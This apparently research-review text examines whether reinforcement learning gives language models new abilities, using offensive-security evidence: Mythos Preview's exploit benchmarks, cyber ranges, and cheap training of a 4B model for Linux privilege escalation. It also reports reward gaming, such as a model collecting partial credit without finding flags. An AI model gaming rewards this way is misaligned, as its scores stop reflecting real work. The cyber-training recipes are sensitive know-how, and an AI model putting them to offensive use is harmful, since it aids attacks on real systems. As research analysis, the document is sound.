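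Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, since the starting model had failed even simple arithmetic puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong tags. These scores cannot distinguish amplification of existing abilities from new ones, because they were not measured at large k, where the model gets many attempts at each problem. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on several harder kinds of puzzle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggest adding fine-tuning data, so even by their account, longer training does not supply the skills or knowledge a model lacks.

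*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *Scaling Up RL*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. In its benchmark totals, more questions lost a verified solution after RLVR than gained one, at the sampling budgets used.

The best evidence that length matters comes from a much smaller experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so they could check every step it wrote. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems does not fit within that limit, so the model has to find valid shortcuts that merge several steps into one. Before RLVR, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RLVR, it could solve problems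 at those levels within 16 attempts.

At first, training mainly strengthened the ordinary steps. Merged steps, which act as shortcuts, started to become more frequent after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary ones only at about 12,500. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that RLVR only amplifies abilities the model already has.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model learns to imitate its own successful attempts, did not produce the same result. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method handles failed attempts. RFT copies everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid steps. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them.

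The token limit makes the result harder to interpret. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved the same problems by ordinary steps, so the gain may have been a shorter route to the answer. A follow-up on simplifying logic circuits used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model. After RLVR, the model could produce within 16 attempts compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. Because the starting model did sometimes produce them, RLVR was at least partly amplifying an existing ability, though by a very large amount.

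### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan and colleagues designed a test in which they knew the component skills exactly. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names. They first used RFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions and used RLVR to train the model to predict outputs. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a function to the output of another, and so on. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the RLVR stage.

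RLVR on single functions raised accuracy on Level 1 to about 90%, but accuracy stayed near zero from Level 3 upwards. A model that applied three functions in turn, each correctly 90% of the time, would solve about 73% of Level 3 problems. Accumulated small errors therefore cannot explain the failure, although they could in the 32-step example. In most of its wrong answers, the trained model ignored the composition or misread the order of the functions.

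Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4, although the training included neither level. RFT on the same problems reached only 15% on Level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% on Level 3.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models when each had many attempts at a problem. On Levels 1 and 2, the trained model's lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On Level 5, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide such a gain.

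The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After RLVR on string functions alone, a model that knew the basics of Countdown improved from about 17% to 35% on problems with three numbers. A model with the same RLVR training that had not learned the basics failed completely.

Whether composing old skills counts as a new capability depends partly on the definition. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems. A sceptic can reply that the starting model already composed two functions correctly in some attempts, and that RLVR could not have worked without those successes to reinforce. On that reading, training amplified the model's existing ability to compose functions on Level 2, which also improved its results on the higher levels.

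Both descriptions can be true. Mroueh's idealised theory optimises the outputs for each task separately, so a success rate of zero stays at zero. A real network uses the same weights for every task, so strengthening a method on tasks where it sometimes works can make it work on tasks where it never did before. Requiring every component of a new ability to be new would also be too strict, since programmers write new programs with existing instructions. Judged by success at very large k, the Level 5 result is a strong candidate for a new capability, though 1,024 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.3%.

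Other experiments found composition harder to teach. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but they almost always failed to generalise to problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues blame the training tasks, which never rewarded combining skills.

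*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The researchers used GRPO to train models on data structure operations, such as inserting or deleting a list item. Training on single operations brought little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while training on the sequences improved both. The difference was largest on tasks that branch into separate calculations and later merge the results. On these, a model trained on single steps did those steps almost perfectly, but its score on the whole task soon fell to near zero as the problems grew longer. If security tasks behave the same way, training on many short exercises that each cover one step of an attack may do little to improve performance on a cyber range.

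Rewarding composition may not be enough if the model has not been trained on examples of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR on problems with three to five linked parts worked when earlier SFT had included problems with two linked parts. Without them, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. This is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, likely because their model trained on two-function problems that it could already solve sometimes. A model that cannot link two parts will almost never link three, so it will almost never earn a reward.

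### How earlier training sets the limit

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained, so a skill that seems new after reinforcement learning may have come from pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all the data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from four ranges of difficulty. An attempt counted as correct only if the answer and every reasoning step were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

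On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model solved only sometimes, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard produced smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the two views describe different tasks, because RLVR makes a model more consistent on what pretraining covered well and extends what it can do on tasks at the edge of its ability.

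Another experiment put the same kind of arithmetic in a second story setting and varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of that setting's simplest problems. When the share was zero or 0.1%, RLVR failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. When it was 1%, RLVR succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed a small amount of earlier exposure to the setting, but simple problems were enough.

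Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, which is continued training on a specialised corpus between pretraining and fine-tuning. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when most of the computation went to mid-training, while problems with 15 to 20 operations benefited from a larger share of RLVR. Rewarding correct intermediate steps raised pass@1 on those longer problems by another 4 to 5%.

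This is the clearest account of when RLVR teaches a model new abilities, but it is based on tiny models and one family of artificial problems. The limit of 128 attempts is also low, so the models may have been able to solve some of the problems counted as unsolved 1 or 2% of the time.

### Meeting the conditions on security tasks

In all the favourable results, the model must already have the component skills, and some of its training tasks must be at the edge of its ability. If the final task requires combining skills, the reward must depend on combining them. Partial credit and longer training help, but not every successful experiment used them. None of these experiments used security tasks, and the models that improved had at most 8 billion parameters.

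Finding security tasks at the edge of a model's ability would take a lot of agent time. Cai and colleagues sample each problem 768 times per round, which is practical for short mathematical answers. GPT-5.5 averages about 70 minutes per *ExploitGym* task, so one such round over all 898 tasks would take roughly 800,000 hours of agent time. A developer would have to use far fewer attempts, and then could not tell a task that the model solves once in 200 attempts from one that it never solves.

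Partial credit is easier to arrange, because ExploitBench already grades attacks in five tiers and a training checker could reward each tier separately. But a model might then learn to reach the lower tiers reliably without reaching the top one, since GRPO rewards the best attempt in a group even when none of them fully succeeds.

Worked solutions are harder to obtain for the strongest models. Cai and colleagues relied on a teacher that could solve problems their models could not. A developer whose model is already the best available has no such teacher, and would have to get solutions from human experts or break the task into parts that the model can sometimes complete.

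## The view that general training, not security training, explains the large jumps

On one view, the large jumps in security ability come from general training that makes a model better at writing code, reasoning and working alone for long periods, and RLVR on security tasks adds comparatively little. If so, a developer may not need a collection of security tasks. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release, largely because of its security skills. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to have those skills.

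### What Mythos Preview could do

The clearest improvement was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

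In the test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model receives crashes in 50 categories and makes five attempts per category, 250 in all. To succeed, it must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires running code that JavaScript alone does not allow. If the 181 successes came from those 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%.

That number overstates the breadth of the skill. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from, so the test was closer to 250 attempts at one task than to 250 separate tasks. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably. Both versions left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences.

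A wider test gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes next. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest tiers in roughly 250 to 275 cases, tier 3 once and the top tier never. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest tiers 595 times, roughly twice as often, and the top tier on ten targets. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference at the top tier, because if the two models were equally able, all ten successes would go to Mythos Preview only about once in a thousand times. Even so, Mythos Preview reached the top tier in only 0.14% of its attempts.

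On cyber ranges, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the 32-step corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. On AISI's expert-level CTF challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

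*ExploitGym* allows a comparison with other developers' models. The table shows how many tasks each model solved within two hours, with standard defences switched off.

| Model | Total (of 898) | Applications (520) | Browser engine (185) | Kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
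| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These totals count only exploits that used the intended bug. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags by any route and Opus 4.6 captured 36, which makes the gain over the older model about sixfold instead of tenfold.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where the browser engine's sandbox stays on. The test had two versions, and each model got three trials per bug in each. One version added automatic prompts to use the remaining turns or to finish in time. Mythos Preview's score of 21 out of 41 bugs combines both versions. No other model achieved arbitrary code execution with the standard test software, and GPT-5.5's two successes came with proprietary software. Memory of published exploits does not seem to explain the result. For one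 bug, Mythos Preview built a nearly deterministic exploit, while the public ones worked only some of the time. One of the benchmark's creators had privately discussed the same plan with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

Cheng and colleagues also tested smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They used 12 contracts whose exploits became public after every tested model's training data ended, and gave each model eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a total of $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model.

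### How large the step was

The jump to Mythos Preview looks largest when measured from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, because that model was weak at exploitation for its time. GPT-5.4, which AISI had already tested when it published its first results for Mythos Preview, solved 54 *ExploitGym* tasks, and Mythos Preview solved about three times as many. GPT-5.5 reached three-quarters of Mythos Preview's score and solved more kernel tasks.

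*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from *ExploitGym*, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and the smart contracts. Older benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym could not show the lead because the model had almost reached their maximum scores.

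Epoch AI also adjusts the *ExploitGym* scores for tasks that may be impossible. The benchmark's creators estimated privately that 60 to 70% of the bugs allow unauthorised code execution. If 65% do, Mythos Preview solved 27% of the possible tasks and GPT-5.5 solved about 21%.

The improvement in finding bugs is much less certain than the improvement in exploiting them. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for bugs, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. The curl project, whose heavily audited networking library had already been checked with several AI scanners, received one low-severity finding and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview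 was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the apparent jump in exploitation. On the corporate range, the average number of completed steps rose by 38%, but complete attacks went from none to 3 in 10. Greater reliability at each stage could also explain the Firefox result. If a working exploit took 20 dependent stages, each equally likely to succeed, raising a model's success rate at each stage from 79% to 98% could raise its overall success rate from 1% to 72%.

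### Two explanations of the same model

According to Carlini and colleagues, the skills were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. This explanation is plausible for exploitation, which, much like ordinary debugging, requires a model to understand a large codebase, form a hypothesis about it, run the program and revise the hypothesis many times. It is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that most failures were failures of general agentic skill.

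The rival explanation is that Anthropic applied RLVR directly to attack and defence tasks. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the evidence is circumstantial. Security outcomes are easy to check, and there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training coding agents, and it could have turned the security tests from its safety evaluations into training tasks. Sudden gains in one field, such as competition mathematics, have often followed targeted training in that field. Under this explanation, general coding skill still matters, but mainly because it gives the model enough early successes for RLVR to reinforce.

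If the skills came from general training, security should improve roughly in step with coding and research, even on security tasks that nobody would choose for training. Other developers' models should also gain the skills as they get better at coding. If the skills came from direct training, security should improve more than other fields, especially where a checker is easy to build, and a similar training run should greatly improve a weaker model. One version of the hypothesis predicts that existing open models could reach a similar level by about April 2027, a year after the announcement, without a larger base model. These models start from a low level, since the open model GLM-5.1 solved only four *ExploitGym* tasks.

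Mythos Preview also improved outside security, which is some evidence for the general explanation. Progress on Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks became between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster in the period leading up to the model, depending on where the change in pace is placed. The uncertainty is large, and the result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. In an outside test on an unpublished machine learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to research by its staff, but considers the details too sensitive to publish.

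The larger gains in exploitation than in discovery fit direct security training better. A captured flag is an excellent training signal, but it is harder to check automatically that a model has found every serious flaw in a program, so RLVR would tend to improve exploitation more. But the same difference could arise without any security training, because earlier models were already good at finding bugs and an exploit works only if many stages in a row succeed. There is also no benchmark for discovery in source code that still leaves the best models room to improve.

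GPT-5.5's total on *ExploitGym* was more than double that of GPT-5.4, and its kernel successes rose from 1 to 22. This is weaker evidence for the general explanation than it may seem. We would expect two developers to make large gains within months of each other if general training were responsible, but also if both had started training on security tasks, which had become an obvious thing to do. A newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved only 7 tasks, fewer than Opus 4.6. That would count against the general explanation if it had worked for as long, but it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues ran it with safeguards disabled, so the ordinary filters probably do not explain why it stopped early.

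Differences between versions of Mythos Preview may be more informative. Some early tests used an internal checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in security ability. The version released to partners in April was much stronger. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint than in its first evaluation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that completed attacks rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 attempts on the corporate range and from 0 to 3 out of 10 on the industrial range. Chance alone would produce gains at least that large about 18% of the time on the corporate range, 11% on the industrial range, and 2% on both.

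The two checkpoints probably share the same pretraining. If so, later training produced a substantial part of the security ability, which weakens any explanation that relies only on a larger or better pretrained model. The later training may still not have included security tasks, because more reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could have had the same effect.

Nobody outside Anthropic can determine from the training data whether general or security training explains the jumps. The system card describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model behave as a good assistant. It does not list the tasks used in reinforcement learning or how many concerned security. Training the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without, would settle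 the question, but no developer has published such an experiment at this scale.

Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, since Anthropic knows what it trained on. But a company could truthfully say that it did not explicitly train a model to write exploits even if the training included some CTF challenges or tasks that involved reproducing crashes. The "general improvements in code" may also be due in large part to RLVR on programming. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model to write exploits, but weak evidence about how much RLVR in general contributed.

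### Whether knowledge matters more than RLVR

If most security skill comes from what a model learned earlier, adding security knowledge before RLVR should make a large difference, and this can be tested on open models. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) mid-trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on security material. They started with about 65 million tokens of vulnerability records, catalogues of weaknesses, detection rules and defensive guidance. A language model then rewrote this material as explanations, paraphrases, questions and analyses, which came to about 976 million tokens with some general instructions mixed in. After mid-training, the models went through SFT and general preference training.

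The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 13 security tests rose from 48.6% to 62.4% after SFT. Ovadia and colleagues gave the same SFT to a base model without mid-training, and it scored 57.6%, so mid-training added 4.8 percentage points. Training on a different corpus of mostly raw security text, with more than twice as many tokens, gave lower scores on nearly all the benchmarks. Most of these tests are questions about security knowledge and don't involve attacking software.

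The team then ran the same GRPO procedure on MiST-8B and on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, using three tasks:

- matching the description of a vulnerability to a standard category of weakness, with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 otherwise
- predicting the components of the vulnerability's severity rating, with a reward equal to the share of components that were correct
- identifying the category of weakness in a piece of vulnerable code, again with a reward of 1 or 0

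MiST-8B had higher validation accuracy than the original model at every checkpoint and stayed closer to its starting point during training. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that RLVR could refine behaviour already partly present in MiST-8B, while the original model had to change more to reach answers that earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, on synthetic arithmetic, a small amount of prior exposure to a setting determined whether RLVR worked there.

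The result is weaker evidence for the larger claim. A model that begins ahead will remain ahead if RLVR helps both models equally, so higher accuracy throughout does not show that knowledge contributed more than RLVR. The two models differed in their SFT as well as in mid-training. The tasks also favour knowledge. A model that does not know the hundreds of standard weakness categories will rarely name the right one, and a reward of 0 does not indicate which one is right. None of the three tasks involved tools or many turns of interaction, which Ovadia and colleagues list as a limitation.

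Their SFT experiment is more informative because it shows how much each model gained from the same training. They fine-tuned the original and mid-trained models on PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A model scores on a pair only if it labels both functions correctly.

| Starting model | Before task-specific SFT | After task-specific SFT |
|---|---|---|
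| Qwen3-8B | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| MiST-8B | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| MiST-32B | 8.6% | 16.4% |

The stronger starting models gained more from the same training, so a better starting model does not necessarily leave less to gain, although this evidence comes from SFT and not RLVR. The models also remained poor at the task. Labelling a vulnerable function and its repaired version by coin toss would get both right 25% of the time. All the models scored below that, so they must often have given both functions the same label.

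### Learning from verified solutions

Demonstrations of security work can also produce large gains without reinforcement learning. *CTF-Dojo* (2025) provides 658 CTF challenges that run in isolated containers, and used SFT to train models on 486 attempts that the checker had confirmed as successful. Unlike in RLVR, the models learned only from successes. Scores on three CTF benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 percentage points, and the best model, with 32 billion parameters, reached a pass@1 of 31.9%.

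*Cyber-Zero* (2025) took published accounts of how people had solved CTF challenges and had language models simulate the sessions that might have led to those solutions, without running the challenges. SFT on the simulated sessions raised scores by up to 13.1 points. The two projects had similar gains, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing how such work proceeds, and that a perfectly verified record is not essential. However, the projects used different models and training sets, so this is not a controlled comparison.

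Neither project trained a matching model with RLVR, so neither can show that demonstrations work better. They do show that a developer should measure what SFT achieves before crediting RLVR with a gain, because most of the improvement in a model trained with both may come from the demonstrations.

With Feyospace-v1, SFT on verified solutions took a model beyond vulnerability reproduction but not as far as full control of the target. Full control is also where Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessors. In the test on open-source projects, it was the first of these models to achieve full control, while its count of ordinary crashes only about doubled. Demonstrations can evidently teach a model some of the work between a crash and an exploit, but this result is no evidence that demonstrations alone would reproduce the jump of April 2026.

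## What the training adds to small models

Small open models fail most security tasks, so training has plenty of room to improve them. Academic groups can also afford to measure each stage of training separately. They can leave some kinds of task out of training and test the model on them afterwards to see whether the gains carry over.

### Gaining administrator rights on Linux

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), from TU Wien, reports the most carefully controlled of these experiments. The team trained Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on Linux privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary user account and must gain access to root, the account that controls the whole system, by finding a configuration mistake. A file that only root can read holds a new random secret for each attempt, and the checker uses that secret to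 confirm success.

The final test was an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The main score was the share of attempts that reached root within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus any tool calls it makes in reply.

The training machines came from ten generators. Each generator builds machines with one family of weakness, such as a reused password or a scheduled task that an ordinary user can alter, and varies the usernames, passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs. Normann and colleagues used separate pools of these values for the training machines and for a held-out set of generated machines, and removed the benchmark's values from both. In one family, for example, the training machines used 24 vulnerable programs and the held-out machines used 3 others. They used only the held-out machines to choose the reward and the final checkpoint.

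Ten of the 12 benchmark scenarios belong to families that the model trained on. A high score on those ten shows that the model can recognise a familiar weakness on an unfamiliar machine, but it does not show how well the model handles unfamiliar weaknesses.

Training began with SFT on 2,000 successful attempts by a larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers tried six versions of these demonstrations. In the best version, the teacher had only the information the student would have, and the demonstrations included its full reasoning. The model trained on that version succeeded on 73.2% of held-out attempts, compared with 65.2% for the best version in which the teacher was given the solution. A teacher given the solution skips the searching and the recovery from mistakes, and the student seems to need examples of both.

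RLVR then continued from the SFT model, with eight rollouts on each of ten machines per step. The table gives the benchmark results.

| Model | Successes within 20 rounds (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49 (40.8%) |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT | 95 (79.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT and RLVR | 112 (93.3%) |
| Gemma 4 31B, without this training | 97 (80.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 (99.2%) |
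| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 (100%) |

SFT accounts for 46 of the 63 additional successes, or 73%. But each stage removed about two-thirds of the failures it started with, 46 of 71 (65%) for SFT and 17 of the remaining 25 (68%) for RLVR. Normann and colleagues expected RLVR to need SFT first and report no run with RLVR alone.

Two scenarios account for 11 of the 17 extra successes after RLVR. After SFT, the model solved the scenario with a weak root password in 5 of 10 attempts and the one with a flawed scheduled task in 4 of 10, and it often ran out of rounds on both. After RLVR, it solved both in every attempt. This is a clear example of amplification, because the model could already solve both scenarios after SFT, and RLVR made it do so reliably and within the round limit.

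A test limited to 20 rounds measures speed as well as skill. DeepSeek V3.2, another large open model, succeeded in 52.5% of attempts within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. With only five rounds, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. In a repeat test with 240 attempts, tripling the limit to 60 rounds raised the original Qwen3 4B's score only from 42.1% to 47.5%, so lack of time doesn't explain its weakness.

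The same repeat test also compared three prompts. With a minimal prompt, the original model's score halved to 21.7%, while the fully trained model scored between 88.3% and 91.7% with all three. A good prompt can therefore supply part of the guidance that training added, and the measured gain depends on how much the prompt helps the untrained model.

The two training runs behind the final model cost about $121 in rented computing, excluding the demonstrations, the tuning and the rejected variants. The RLVR stage took about 11.5 hours on four graphics cards. A risk assessment that tests a small model only before such training could record less than half the score that a user can reach for that sum once the weights are released, at least on weaknesses for which practice machines are easy to generate. Practising exploits on real software is much slower.

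### When training continues too long

Normann and colleagues compared four rewards. All of them gave +1 for reaching root and −1 for failing, and subtracted 0.05 if the agent made an unusable tool call. The first had no other terms, the second added a bonus of up to 1 for finishing in few rounds, the third added a bonus of up to 0.1 for using little model and tool time, and the fourth added both bonuses. Only successful attempts could earn a bonus, so every success scored higher than every failure.

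Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the researchers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps with 100 attempts on held-out machines. The SFT model had scored 76% on such machines.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Success at best checkpoint | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 400 | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus (chosen) | 300 | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% |

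Success on the training machines stayed high throughout, so Normann and colleagues interpret the falls as overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to the tasks it practised on. Of the four rewards, only the round bonus provides strong evidence of this. With 100 attempts per checkpoint, chance can easily move a score by 5 points, and the best of ten checkpoints will tend to score higher than the last even if the model's ability hasn't changed. The 15-point fall with the round bonus is too large to explain this way. By step 1,000, that model had lost everything it had gained from RLVR on the held-out machines.

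The likely cause is that agents trained with the round bonus learned a shortcut. In their first round, they often tried familiar exploits before they had seen any evidence that those exploits would work. Guessing from a short list of known weaknesses often works on the training machines, but an agent needs to examine an unfamiliar machine first.

The way the reward is calculated may explain why the pressure for speed continued. Once all eight rollouts on a machine succeed, the success-only reward gives no further training signal. With the round bonus, a success in round 4 earns 0.4 more than one in round 12, so the updates keep favouring speed even when every rollout succeeds. With the time bonus, the rewards for two successes can differ by at most 0.1, and this version of GRPO does not enlarge that difference by dividing by the standard deviation.

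Ten families of weakness make a narrow training set compared with the 136,000 tasks in *Scaling Up RL*, so longer training may still help when the tasks are more varied. A developer with a small collection of security tasks should still expect the useful part of training to be short, and won't be able to tell from a rising training score when it has ended.

### The weakness left out of training

The researchers deliberately left one family of tasks out of every stage of training. It involves a user account with permission to control Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. To succeed, the agent must gain root access to the machine itself, not just inside a container.

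The fully trained model solved each of the other 11 scenarios in all 10 attempts, but it solved this one in only 2 of 10. Tripling the number of rounds raised that to 3. The SFT model had solved it in none of its 10 attempts, but a rise from 0 to 2 could easily be chance. Gemma 4 31B, with no training on these tasks, solved it in all 10. Normann and colleagues conclude that "transfer holds within families, not across".

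In the failed attempts, the agent noticed the Docker permission every time and usually became root inside a container, but then repeated actions that did not work until the rounds ran out. The researchers tentatively suggest that it got stuck because the 4-billion-parameter model knows too little about Docker and RLVR tends to amplify behaviour already present after pretraining. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding with synthetic arithmetic that a model needs some earlier exposure.

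Gemma's success is only limited support for this explanation. Gemma is nearly eight times larger than Qwen3 4B, had different pretraining and used a reasoning mode, so it may have been better at abandoning a failed approach, regardless of what it knew about Docker. A cleaner test would be to teach Qwen3 4B some general facts about Docker before the same RLVR and see whether it scored higher.

The larger limit is that the result covers only one family of weaknesses, tested with one scenario. Ten attempts are enough to distinguish 2 successes from 10 on that scenario, but not to predict how the model would do on other unfamiliar weaknesses. Another scenario, in which the user may run any command as root without a password, also had no direct counterpart in training. The trained model solved it every time, but so did the original Qwen3 4B, so that scenario can't be used to measure transfer.

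The experiment's limited evidence favours the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable. Only the results on the unfamiliar weakness support the view that general training matters most. On familiar weaknesses, specialised training made up for a large difference in size. Qwen3 14B, from the same model family, solved 51.7% of the benchmark with reasoning switched on, far less than the trained 4-billion-parameter model.

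### Learning to wait for the answer

RLVR can also raise a model's score by teaching it to use its tools properly. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built Random-Crypto, a generator of cryptography exercises. Each exercise hides a flag behind one of 50 kinds of flawed or simple encryption. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for about 250 steps, without doing any SFT of their own. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt.

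The best-supported result is that the trained model solved far more exercises within eight attempts. Pass@8 reached 0.88 after training without hints, and 0.90 both with hints throughout and with hints removed halfway. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting starting scores. Its introduction gives 0.35, while its results imply 0.10, the untrained model's score on the full test set of 50 exercises. The text also says the scores after training cover only easy exercises. If so, 0.10 is the wrong baseline, and the gain may be nearer 53 percentage points than 78.

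The model was still far from reliable. After training without hints, it solved only 24% of the exercises in at least five of eight attempts, up from 2%. RLVR had mostly turned rare successes into occasional ones. Eight attempts are far too few to show that a capability is new.

Muzsai and colleagues attribute the improvement to better tool use and step-by-step reasoning. At first, the model often wrote suitable code but invented an answer in the same message, before the code had run. The reward therefore penalised invented output and flags submitted before the model had done any work. During training, the share of attempts with code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, and the share with a correctly formatted answer rose from about 40% to nearly 80%.

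The timing suggests that tool use explains only part of the gain. Most of the improvement in running code came in the first 30 steps, and the improvement in formatting came in the first 50, but the share of training exercises solved rose gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole run. After the early steps, the model may have been learning which method suits which kind of encryption, though no experiment separated that from more careful use of Python.

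The training exercises also had to be easy. A correct flag earned the full reward of 1.0, but an attempt could earn 0.2 for a valid tool call, 0.5 for code that ran and 0.1 for the right answer format. On harder exercises, the model hardly ever found the flag and learned to collect these smaller rewards instead. Partial credit therefore doesn't make up for a lack of successes if the model can earn it without getting closer to a solution.

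### Transfer to other challenges

Muzsai and colleagues tested the same models on 120 challenges from picoCTF, a public CTF competition that covers web security, forensics and program analysis as well as cryptography. Pass@8 rose to 0.18 both for the model trained with hints and for the one whose hints were later removed. The paper's text gives the starting score as 0.10, but its results table implies 0.07. The model trained without hints reached only 0.08, a gain of 0.01, although it had been the most consistent of the three on Random-Crypto. Hints therefore made a large difference to transfer but little difference to pass@8 on Random-Crypto. The agent also handled attached files inefficiently, and 95 of the 120 challenges had them, so the test could detect only some of any skill that transferred.

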